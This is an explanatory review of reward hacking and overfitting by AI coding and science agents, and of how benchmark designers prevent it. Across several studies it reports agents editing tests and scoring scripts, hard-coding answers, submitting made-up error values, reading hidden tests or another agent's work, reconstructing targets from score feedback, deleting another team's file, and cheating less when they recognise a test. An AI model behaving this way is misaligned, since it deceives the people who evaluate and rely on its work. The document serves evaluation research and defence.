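Most scientific benchmarks can't create new worlds, so their developers try to hide part of the data they have. ScienceAgentBench, whose data-analysis tasks come from published research, has two such safeguards. Its developers removed a few points from the test sets, so if a program loads the original public dataset, its output no longer matches the reference. In machine-learning tasks, they also replaced the test labels with dummy values so the agent can't copy them.

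The dummy labels hide the test answers, as on Kaggle. The missing points reveal when a program fetches the public copy of the data. Neither safeguard helps if the task is to analyse one complete file, because the agent's method then never has to work on any other data.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found out what can happen without such safeguards. They wanted to know whether agents could improve on the best published models for scientific prediction problems. In a pilot study with 12 tasks, they gave the agent each paper's code and data as its researchers had released them. On five of the tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation in at least one of these ways:

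- It reported results on a favourable part of the test set as if they covered all of it.
- It used information from the test set to choose models or settings.
- It replaced the official measure with its own or edited the evaluation script.
- It hard-coded final outputs or copied predictions from earlier runs.

Editing the evaluation script is tampering, whereas tuning on the test set can lead to ordinary overfitting. Zhong and colleagues note that none of this requires bad intent, because research code often lacks a clear metric, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script. An agent that has to fill in the missing parts can easily do so in a way that favours its own model.

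They then built AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks. They reproduced each published result, fixed the data splits, and made the test set inaccessible to the agent. The agent works with training data and, where available, validation data. A separate agent runs the submission on the test set, and another checks the record of the run for misconduct. For two of the benchmarks, they set aside part of the training data for validation because the rules did not allow choosing a model by its test score.

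The auditing agents found no misconduct in any of the runs under these rules. This result is more credible because auditors from three model families had flagged every known case of cheating in the pilot. But Zhong and colleagues also repaired the unclear measures and scripts and changed the selection of tasks, so the result doesn't show that hiding the test set prevented misconduct.

The held-out scores show that the agents made real progress. At least one of the four agents beat the published result on every benchmark, by 1.1% to 64.4%. On a task to find volcanic cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the accuracy score by switching detection models.

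The 64.4% was on a task about power flow in electricity grids, and Opus achieved it partly by training the model directly on a version of the evaluation measure. The improvement carried over to new grid states in the held-out data, but this doesn't show whether the model also improved in ways the measure doesn't cover.

### A benchmark that scores agents on data they can see

*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) gives agents eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, such as building a fast approximation to computationally intensive simulations of merging black holes. A separate evaluator runs each submission on the task's complete validation set and computes the score with fixed code that the agents can read but not change.

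This arrangement prevents an agent from grading itself, and it was needed. Two agents had checked their waveform models on only 20 and 64 of the 200 validation simulations, respectively. Others had used an easier measure than the task required. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models with made-up error values on four tasks.

The same findings imply that the agents had the validation data, since an agent can't test its model on 20 validation simulations without access to them. Islam and colleagues don't say outright what was in the workspace, but at least the waveform task appears to be a visible-only check with an independent scorer.

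Visible validation data matters more here because agents tried many approaches to each task. The instructions required at least 20 different ones, and agents tried up to 49. Choosing among them by validation error probably inflates the score most on a task that asks for an explicit waveform formula, because its validation set has only 20 simulations.

The inflation can't have been large everywhere. On the waveform task, the best agent's error was about 30 times the target, whereas an agent that had stored the validation waveforms could have scored almost perfectly. The results are harder to interpret on the easiest task, predicting the frequencies at which a black hole vibrates after a merger. Five agents drew smooth curves through tabulated values and got identical errors of around one part in a trillion. Interpolation from a table without the validation points could plausibly be that accurate,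 but a table that included them would have scored at least as well, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of table the agents used.

Two of the eight tasks avoid this problem. In one, the agent must choose a small set of template signals for searching detector data, and the evaluator tests the set on waveforms that the agent has never seen. A human-designed set needed 27 templates to cover half of these waveforms, while the best agent's set needed 63. In the other, the agent must derive a new kind of waveform from theory and receives no target waveforms.

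### Tasks that ask for one number about one file

Many scientific tasks can't be checked on hidden datasets because the question is about one file, as with the graphene spectrum in Terminal-Bench. An agent completes such a task by reporting the right values, but this doesn't show that it has a reliable method.

In an invented example, a laboratory records the decay of a radioactive sample with a half-life of 10 minutes and asks an agent to calculate the half-life. The detector registers 10,000 counts per minute from the sample at the start, plus a constant 20 from background radiation. The agent does not subtract the background. The measured rate falls from 10,020 to 2,520 in 20 minutes, so the agent calculates a half-life of 10.04 minutes, which passes any reasonable check.

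The laboratory uses the same program on a much weaker sample of the same substance, which starts at 100 counts per minute. With the background included, the rate falls from 120 to 45 in 20 minutes, and the program reports a half-life of 14.1 minutes. The program made the same mistake with the strong sample, but it wasn't noticeable in that result. A benchmark with only the strong sample would have accurately recorded a correct answer.

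How much a pass reveals about the method depends on which quantity the agent has to report. If the value is in the literature, an agent can pass without analysing the file. Using a freshly measured sample with no published value prevents this, but the check would still miss the forgotten background. Requiring several quantities helps more, because a wrong method passes only if it gets all of them right. It helps less if one mistake affects them all in the same way or, as here, hardly affects any of them.

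A single dataset is least informative about whether the agent's quoted uncertainty is correct. If it is correct, the agent's estimate should fall within the quoted uncertainty of the true value about 68% of the time. If the agent quotes only a third of the correct uncertainty, its estimate still falls within the quoted range 26% of the time, so one such result does little to rule out overconfidence. Over ten independent datasets, the chance that every estimate falls within twice the quoted uncertainty is 63% if the uncertainty is correct, and less than 0.1% if it is a third of the correct size.

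## Experiments that change what the agent sees, is told or is rewarded for

Most comparisons of visible and hidden scores keep the agent's working conditions fixed, so they can't show which condition produced the gap. Several research teams have varied these conditions by hiding answers, changing the number of examples, rewording the instructions or allowing more time, and then examined what the agents built.

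### Memorised answers in a Quran recitation task

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that used autoresearch, one of the search strategies tested on SpecBench. The agent edits one file without supervision, runs a scoring program, and keeps each change that improves the score.

The task came from a working app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The agent's program receives an error-prone speech-recognition transcript. It must decide which verses the person recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that contain no recitation. Its score is

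score = detection error + split error + rejection error

Lower is better, and the starting program, which rejects every recording, scores 2.0.

Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) made three runs each, with a limit of 30 changes or one hour. In the first stage, the scoring program used the same 258 recordings the agent was working on, so this was a visible-only check. The scoring program also printed the correct verse numbers for each recording the agent's program got wrong.

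Codex had a mean error of 0.0071 and Claude Code 0.0783, an apparent elevenfold advantage for Codex. The researchers then searched the finished programs for the dataset's six-digit verse numbers. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude Code's contained none. A few such numbers could be legitimate, for example to mark where a chapter begins, but one Codex program included an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer.

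All six runs found the same general method, which standardises the spelling, uses short sequences to locate the chapter, and aligns the transcript with the text. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 changes with errors of 0.062 to 0.088. Codex was already ahead at that point, at 0.026 to 0.044, but it gained most of its apparent lead later, while adding special cases. The instructions did not forbid memorising. Two of Codex's programs ended with a lower error than the researchers' own answer key, which had an error of about 0.008 because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent.

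For the second stage, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They set aside 107 recordings as hidden cases and left the agents 151.
- The scoring program stopped printing the correct answers.
- The instructions told both agents about the hidden recordings and warned that memorised answers would not transfer.
- Each run started from a fresh copy of the project, cut off from all other runs.

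They tightened the isolation after a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version history, and they discarded the affected runs.

| Mean error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, supplied recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second stage, supplied recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second stage, hidden recordings, detection and split only | 0.121 | 0.085 |
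| Second stage, hidden recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex's new programs contained no hard-coded verse numbers, and their core method transferred better than Claude Code's. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected the opposite. Codex's hidden errors on detection and splitting also varied less, from 0.079 to 0.088, compared with 0.080 to 0.153 for Claude Code.

The full score reverses the order because of one recording. The hidden set contains only two recordings without recitation, so failing to reject one of them adds 0.5 to a program's error. One Codex program made this mistake, which also explains why the study reports a much larger gap between supplied and hidden recordings for Codex (0.231) than for Claude Code (0.052). Without the rejection error, the gaps are 0.065 and 0.052.

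With three runs per agent, these differences are only suggestive. If the two agents were equally good, all three Codex runs would still beat all three Claude Code runs one time in 20. The count of hard-coded verse numbers is better evidence, because anyone can repeat it on the published programs and it was zero for every Claude Code run in the first stage.

The study doesn't show which of its four changes stopped the memorising. It credits "one paragraph of disclosure" in its conclusion, but states in its analysis that the effects of the four changes can't be separated. Withholding the answers may have been enough on its own, since Codex's late changes had relied on the printed verse numbers. The study also doesn't show whether the memorising programs were any worse on new recordings, because the first stage had no hidden set. An entry that matches only one garbled transcript would lower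 the visible error but probably wouldn't change any other result.

The best program from the second stage now runs in the app, replacing a pipeline that developers built by hand over months. The researchers report that its error on the hidden recordings is about a tenth of the old pipeline's (0.079 against 0.760). Much of that difference comes from one recording that the old pipeline failed to reject. On detection and splitting alone, the new program's error is about a third of the old one's. The researchers chose this program using the hidden scores, so its reported error may be slightly too low.

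### More examples, or an instruction to self-test

If agents overfit to the provided cases, an evaluator might provide fewer. Wang and colleagues tested two AgentSWE tasks with zero, one, two or four provided cases. In each condition, Codex with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built the requested agent three times. The table gives the average score out of 100 on the same four hidden cases, with the standard deviation across builds in brackets.

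| Task | No provided cases | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 (0.0) | 34.3 (6.0) | 33.2 (28.8) |
| Turning documents into editable slides | 4.2 (7.2) | 33.5 (15.0) | 15.2 (1.8) |

Without examples, the delivered agents hardly worked. The examples show how to start an agent and what output it must produce, and in AgentSWE they are also the only source of feedback during development. Removing them leaves nothing to overfit, but it also takes away much of what the agent doing the development needs to build anything useful.

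The comparison between two and four cases is less clear. On the slides task, the average fell by 18 points. The agents could have fitted their work to the extra examples, but with three builds per condition, a difference of that size could also arise by chance. On the PDF task, the average did not change, but the builds with four cases varied too much for that to mean anything. Scores vary widely even under identical conditions. On another AgentSWE task, GPT-5.6 Sol's three builds scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

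Wang and colleagues also added advice to the instructions. In one version, they told the builder to write more test cases and run its agent from start to finish. The average hidden score rose from 29.6 to 31.2 on the slides task and from 39.2 to 48.9 on the PDF task, though the PDF gain is within the normal variation between builds. In another version, they prescribed a design for the agent, which made no difference on the PDF task and lowered the slides score to 7.4.

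The self-testing instruction at least called for new cases, but the builder writes them from its own reading of the requirement. If it has misunderstood or overlooked something, its tests will probably have the same fault.

### An extra hour to check the work

Cole and colleagues tested what happens when agents check more carefully against the cases they already have. They took finished full-length runs on two OWE-Bench tasks, concrete buildings and page layout, and gave the agents one more hour. Some agents received a neutral instruction, while others had to compare each change with their current submission on the provided cases and keep the original if no change did better.

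The agents followed the instruction, resubmitting their work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral wording. But their hidden scores did not improve. The difference was −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7), so the experiment rules out all but a small benefit on these two tasks.

In nearly nine out of ten runs where the extra hour made the work worse, the score on the provided cases stayed level or rose, so an agent that compared the two versions on those cases would have seen no reason to return to the earlier version. Running the same cases again can't rule out a solution that already passes them, as with the wrong programs that share an untested flaw.

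Other OWE-Bench results suggest that agents usually do check their work. In the tasks on reconstructing 3D parts, 92% of the programs from six models compared the finished part with the drawing or scan. These programs had about the same visible–hidden gap as the programs that made no such comparison.

Instructions about method also had little effect on scores elsewhere in the benchmark. When Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work before writing code, the agents searched the web in 79 of 80 runs but scored the same as agents given the same instruction without web access.

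The stated time limit was an exception. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Most of its runs with the eight-hour limit still finished within four hours. Opus appears to plan its work around the deadline, and it did more engineering when the deadline was later. On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and got the same score whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

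### Tests that contradict the instructions

When an agent's work on an ordinary task falls short, the task may be hard, the agent may have fitted the tests, or both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that ambiguity by altering tests from LiveCodeBench's programming puzzles and from SWE-bench so that no correct program could pass. For example, if a function should return 4 for the input 2, an altered test might require 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for that input.

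The instructions told agents to follow the written specification when it conflicted with the tests, and not to edit the tests. Any pass therefore means the agent broke its instructions, and the researchers call the pass rate the cheating rate. A language model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that the original developers' fix and an empty submission both failed each altered test.

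OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered value.

These rates combine several faults. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly tampered with the tests by editing them. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs used hard-coding, recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer. Others counted how often the test had called a function, so that the same input could give 4 the first time and 5 the next. Some returned an object that evaluates as equal to anything the test compares it with.

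#### Hiding or locking the tests

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on SWE-bench almost to zero. This was nearly inevitable, because an agent that can't see the tests has no way to know which wrong answer would pass, so the drop doesn't show that the agents became more willing to follow the specification. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Making the tests readable but not editable preserved scores on solvable tasks. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing special cases for the tests they could read.

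#### Wording, feedback and a way out

The researchers compared four sets of instructions on puzzles with contradictory tests. All four forbade editing the tests. The loosest told the agent to write a program that follows the specification and passes all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape the code to pass.

GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose wording to 1% under the strictest wording, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect scores on the original puzzles. Instructions can therefore change this behaviour without making an agent less capable, so it is plausible that disclosure alone contributed to the result in the Quran study.

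The wording of the instructions mattered much less on larger software tasks. On SWE-bench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with strict instructions and 66% with looser ones. The rates for Claude Opus 4.1 were 50% and 55%.

Letting agents submit up to ten times, and telling them after each failed submission which tests had failed, raised the average pass rate across models on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the average cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

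Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a run by reporting that the task needed human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. OpenAI's models may therefore have cheated in some cases because they kept getting failures and had no honest way to end the run.

The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't measure the share of wrong passes on an ordinary benchmark, because agents often pass sound tests by solving the task. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found that hard-coding was rare on puzzles with sound tests and common on the few with faulty ones. Impossible tasks show what an agent will do when it can't pass honestly, and hard but solvable tasks may put it in a similar position.

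### Rewarding a model for passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If a model is rewarded for passing tests it can see, a hard-coded answer earns the same reward as a general solution.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, says that the model sometimes wrote special cases to pass tests. Most often it wrote code that returned the expected values directly, but sometimes it edited the tests. Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

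The behaviour usually followed a run of failures. The model would try several general solutions, run the tests, debug, and finally add a special case, often acknowledging it in a code comment. This was most likely when tests conflicted or when unusual inputs didn't fit the general method. This matches the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that agents cheat more when they can submit repeatedly.

Anthropic found the problem with automated classifiers that scanned records from training. User testing had not revealed it, because it was rare in normal use. The company changed the training before release and says this greatly reduced the behaviour, but the card gives no rates. Anthropic advises developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing on a single file.

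Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 discusses the problem under reward hacking. According to a forum post that quotes the card (Taucher, 2025), its two examples are hard-coding expected values and writing "insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests. That definition is broad enough to include some ordinary overfitting. Anthropic later corrected its published figures for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, one of the card's tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is evidence from outside Anthropic of some improvement. OpenAI's models improved less from one generation to the next.

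*Reward Hacking* summarizes more recent results for Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution.

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
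| Using a computer's graphical interface, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model has the lower rate in every row, but it still cheated on more than a third of the coding problems when it wasn't told not to. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. If so, the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of three attempts. With instructions against hacking, Opus 4.6's rate was lower on coding but higher on the graphical tasks.

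### Whether newer models cheat less

In a December TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

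*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two Google models released in the same month, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Most of these comparisons are between companies, so they are weak evidence about how any one company's models have changed.

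They are weaker still as evidence about overfitting, because Gray Swan counts a much wider range of behaviour as cheating. Faisal's description of the test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could stop doing such things and still tune its programs too closely to the supplied examples. In OWE-Bench, deliberate exploits explain very little of the gap between visible and hidden scores.

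Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a benchmark that looks like a test of honesty could understate how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

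In the same post, peralice describes running Fable 5.2 on a speed task with known weaknesses from Terminal-Bench 4.0, with the target raised so that the model could not easily reach it. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the verifier measured and tailored many of its optimisations to the evaluation data. This is a single task, but it is closer to a visible-only check than most published cheating tests.

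It is not yet known whether training explains the gaps on engineering tasks. Cole and colleagues suggest that some agents may fit their provided cases because their training rewarded them for passing visible tests, but they call this speculative and have not tested it for any model. Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the idea plausible for hard-coding, but gives less support for it in failures such as tuning a building design too closely to the supplied buildings, a mistake a careful engineer could also make. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, reward one for passing visible tests and the other for passing hidden tests, and compare their visible–hidden gaps on new tasks.

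## Design fixes and what they cost

Evaluators can change what a benchmark checks, though usually not how a developer trains a model. Benchmark developers have used or proposed six fixes for checks that use only the supplied data. Most of these fixes rely on hidden cases, which create new problems.

### Asking for a program and running it on new input

If a task asks for software, as Bercovich prefers, the verifier can run it on examples the agent never had.

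New inputs can also reveal that a task's reference solution is overfitted. In Bercovich's example of an invoice-processing task, the task's author invents the typos in the data and also writes the solution that corrects them. The solution therefore fits those typos but could fail on others that are just as realistic.

Scoring is harder when a correct program gives different results each time. In one of Bercovich's tasks, the agent trains a model that represents words as lists of numbers. A standard check is that "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" should land near "king". Over 25 runs, "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the nearest words. Requiring a place in the top ten would fail some sound models, while accepting the top 75 might pass poor ones. Bercovich never found a satisfactory version of this test.

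This fix doesn't apply to questions about a single file, such as the graphene spectrum in Terminal-Bench.

### Public tests with a private verifier

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents eight hours to speed up a scientific program in each of 32 tasks. The agent can run a public test any number of times. It rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (typically two), and reports whether the results are right and how long the runs took. Afterwards, a private verifier rebuilds the submitted files and runs them, typically on four inputs. Many of these are larger than the public inputs or newly generated for each evaluation. In an airflow simulation, for example, the private inputs use different air speeds and wing angles.

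The score for one task is

r = C · max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is the new program's running time, B is the original's, and C is 1 if the results are correct and 0 if they aren't. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5. Larger inputs expose improvements that matter only on small ones. If a change saves two seconds of start-up time, it scores 0.5 on a four-second input but only 0.05 on a 40-second input.

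Of the 512 submissions, 472 gave correct results on the private inputs, so at most 40 can have worked only on the public ones. The researchers also tested the verifier on two tasks, using 14 program variants that they knew to be valid or invalid. It passed all six valid variants and failed all eight invalid ones. Four of the invalid variants had passed tests of one component and failed only when the verifier ran the whole application. The researchers did not test the verifier this way on the other 30 tasks.

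The private inputs are of the same kind as the public ones, so testing on them doesn't catch a shortcut that works on all inputs of that kind. In one task, the equations have a special form that lets a program solve them directly, without the usual repeated approximation. Liu, Li and colleagues count finding this shortcut as part of the task, but the speed-up may not carry over to other equations.

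### Random inputs compared with a reference program

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 13,000 generated command-line tasks for training agents, each with one of five kinds of verifier.

| Verifier | When a submission passes |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The output equals a stored answer |
| Metric threshold | A measured quantity, such as a speed-up, reaches a set level |
| Adversarial corpus | The program rejects every malicious example and leaves every harmless one intact |
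| Fuzz equivalence | The output matches a reference program's, bit for bit, on N random inputs |
| Multi-protocol | A running service answers real network requests correctly |

Fuzz equivalence testing needs no stored answers, because the reference program computes them when the verifier runs. A submission that only looks up answers to the provided cases would fail almost immediately.

Random tests can easily miss rare errors. If a program is wrong on a share d of inputs, it passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − d)^N. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time. If it is wrong on only one input in a million, such as an empty file, it passes 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to add unusual inputs deliberately, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist advises.

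The random inputs must also be unpredictable. Shao and colleagues describe a decision-making task that generated its data from a seed visible to the agent's program. In a test for such weaknesses, an agent searched about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round of data. It could then work out the best choice for every later round, and its score rose from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. A secret seed, drawn from a range too large to search, would have prevented this.

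A bit-for-bit comparison can reject correct numerical programs, because slightly reordering the arithmetic changes the last digits. In one *Accelerate Bench* task, compiling a physics program for a particular processor changed 662 of 868 output values. The differences disappeared when the compiler stopped merging multiplications with additions. The benchmark sets a numerical tolerance for each task.

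Many research problems have no trusted reference program. If one exists, the evaluator must keep it off the machine that runs the submission so that the submission can't call it.

The *TMAX* tasks use five kinds of verifier, but GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the tasks and judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution. It found that the starting files gave away the answer in another 10.9%. Ivison and colleagues had the same model repair the faulty tasks, then checked that the environments could still be built. They don't report testing whether the repaired verifiers reject wrong solutions.

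### Freezing the submission and scoring it elsewhere

OWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench 3.0 move the agent's finished files to a separate environment for scoring. *OpenFinGym* (2026), a collection of finance tasks, keeps the test answers out of the agent's container throughout the run. The container has the training data and the test inputs, and the agent sends its predictions to a separate program that holds the answers in memory.

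*SkillBuffBench* (2026) also scores frozen predictions against withheld outcomes. It records cryptographic hashes of the inputs and scoring rules with every result, so anyone can confirm that two agents faced the same task. Its developers warn that an agent with network access might still look up the outcome if the data came from a publication.

Isolation alone would not catch the lookup table, so it is useful against overfitting only in combination with hidden cases.

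### Trying to pass without doing the work

Bercovich recommends running "please hack" trials, in which an agent tries to pass each task without solving it, before a benchmark is released. An automated version of these trials for proposed Terminal-Bench tasks led to *Terminal Wrench*, the survey that confirmed 331 exploitable tasks. Bercovich also suggests showing the agent the names and inputs of the test functions. If the agent then succeeds much more often than expected, passing may depend on guessing what the tests check.

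A test that takes less work is to run the verifier on a submission known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. Zhang and colleagues do this when they have a model write a verifier. If the verifier accepts the submission, the model writes another, which replaces the first only if it rejects the same submission.

Testing WildClawBench with an empty submission would have exposed a fault that Shao and colleagues found in it. An agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise and stopped without writing anything. It received full marks, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

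These trials find only the faults that someone thinks to test for. Honest behaviour in ordinary runs is even weaker evidence that a verifier is sound. In a database task that Shao and colleagues examined, a submission could have copied the expected results from a file. The agent wrote a genuine solution, but another agent might copy the results.

### Reporting both scores

Publishing the visible score next to the hidden one shows how much a visible-only check would have overstated success. The hidden score should still decide the ranking, as an extension of the Quran recitation study shows. Askarbekuly and colleagues added three runs with Cursor, another coding agent. All three programs had lower errors on the hidden recordings than on the supplied ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was the reverse of what overfitting produces. But their average hidden error on detection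 and splitting was 0.273, about three times that of Codex's programs. Because Codex's programs had larger gaps, ranking by gap would have favoured the worst programs.

### The forty instrument files, checked again

The laboratory in the invented instrument example could combine these fixes as follows. The numbers are again invented.

1. The instruction asks for a script that finds peaks in future files from this instrument, and states how close a reported peak must be to the expert's.
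2. The agent still gets the 40 files and the expert's lists.
3. The laboratory records 40 more files, gives them new names, has the expert mark them, and stores them on another machine.
4. It writes a program that draws 1,000 artificial curves with known peaks from a secret seed. Some have rare features, such as overlapping peaks.
5. Before using the task, it submits an empty script and a lookup table, and confirms that neither gets any hidden file right.
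6. When the agent finishes, the laboratory copies the script to a clean machine with no network connection and runs it once.

| Submission | 40 supplied files | 40 hidden files | 1,000 artificial curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 100% | 95% | 91% |
| Tuned script | 100% | 65% | 58% |
| Lookup table | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory now ranks the scripts by their scores on the hidden files, so it would install the general method. The artificial curves require no expert time and measure the tuned script's success to within about 3 points, compared with about 15 points for the 40 hidden files. But they may lack some kinds of noise the real instrument produces, so they can't replace the real files.

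If the laboratory can't record more files, it could hide 15 of the original 40, leaving the agent 25 to learn from. Suppose the general method is right on 95% of files in the long run and the tuned script on 65%. The tuned script would then match or beat the general method on the 15 hidden files only about 2% of the time. A script that is right on 85% of files would do so about 27% of the time, so 15 files are too few to separate two good scripts reliably.

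### Hidden cases that ask for more than the description

A hidden test can fail correct work if it requires something that the task description leaves out. In the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code that the problem didn't call for. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned.

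One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are Python notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. Another task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a SymPy function. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three.

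The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. That is still about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that followed every description correctly might therefore score only about 84% unless it guessed the missing details. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Such tests also reward models that remember the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

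SWE-bench Pro has similar faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test required two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a program whose "is not one of" operator had behaved like "is one of", and the tests still require the wrong result.

It isn't always clear whether a hidden test is fair. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, human engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and researchers working with AI agents marked 200. On the tasks the agents flagged, the two groups agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases.

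Bercovich's rule is that a solution which meets the instructions should always pass the tests, though the instructions needn't explain how the tests work. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 programming tasks in a game engine, checked this by linking 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to stated requirements and confirming that the reference solutions passed. Its developers also revised the tests and instructions after studying failures in trial runs. Every agent then had to attempt all the tasks again, because the trial runs had influenced the tests.

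### Hidden data within the agent's reach

Hidden test cases are of little use if the agent can read them. Shao and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task on Ansible, a tool for managing servers, in which the container included both the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 found the tests in a temporary folder and ran them. It also compared its changed files with the developers' versions and found them identical, so the patch it submitted was the developers' own.

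In another task, the agent must train the smallest possible neural network to classify positions in the game Connect-3. The setup software copied the test positions and their correct labels into the agent's environment. A submission could have returned those labels and claimed a network with no parameters, which would have earned the maximum score. The records don't show that the agent did this. Shao and colleagues suggest creating the test set only on the machine that does the scoring.

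Some leaks are harder to foresee. CAISI found that agents had discovered the answer to a security challenge in a configuration file its staff had accidentally left readable.

Repairs may also reach only some users of a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety blocked access to GitHub, where the original fixes are public, when it ran SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that the official version may remain unpatched. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from runs with different protections.

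### Hidden sets that wear out, and the price of secrecy

Every score reveals something about the hidden cases. Suppose the verifier reports the squared error for one hidden number t. An agent that submits 0 and then 1 receives the errors t² and (1 − t)², and can calculate

t = (first error − second error + 1) / 2

If the errors are 9 and 4, the hidden number is 3. When the verifier reports one average error for many numbers, the agent needs about one extra submission per number. Shao and colleagues cite a case from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which an agent used the errors reported over more than 400 submissions to reconstruct hidden targets. This inflated its score by 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1.

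Evaluators can slow this down by giving less feedback, as the Ladder does, or by allowing fewer queries. *OpenFinGym* limits how often an agent can request a score. Evaluators can also keep two hidden sets. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), a study of satellite-image analysis, agents can query a sealed verifier without limit, but the final score comes from other data, so repeated queries make only the feedback set less reliable.

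Publishing a hidden test set makes it less useful faster than repeated queries do. Liu, Li and colleagues plan to release the verifiers for *Accelerate Bench*. This will let outsiders look for faults, but any fixed private inputs in the release will no longer be private. Verifiers that generate new inputs for each evaluation avoid this problem.

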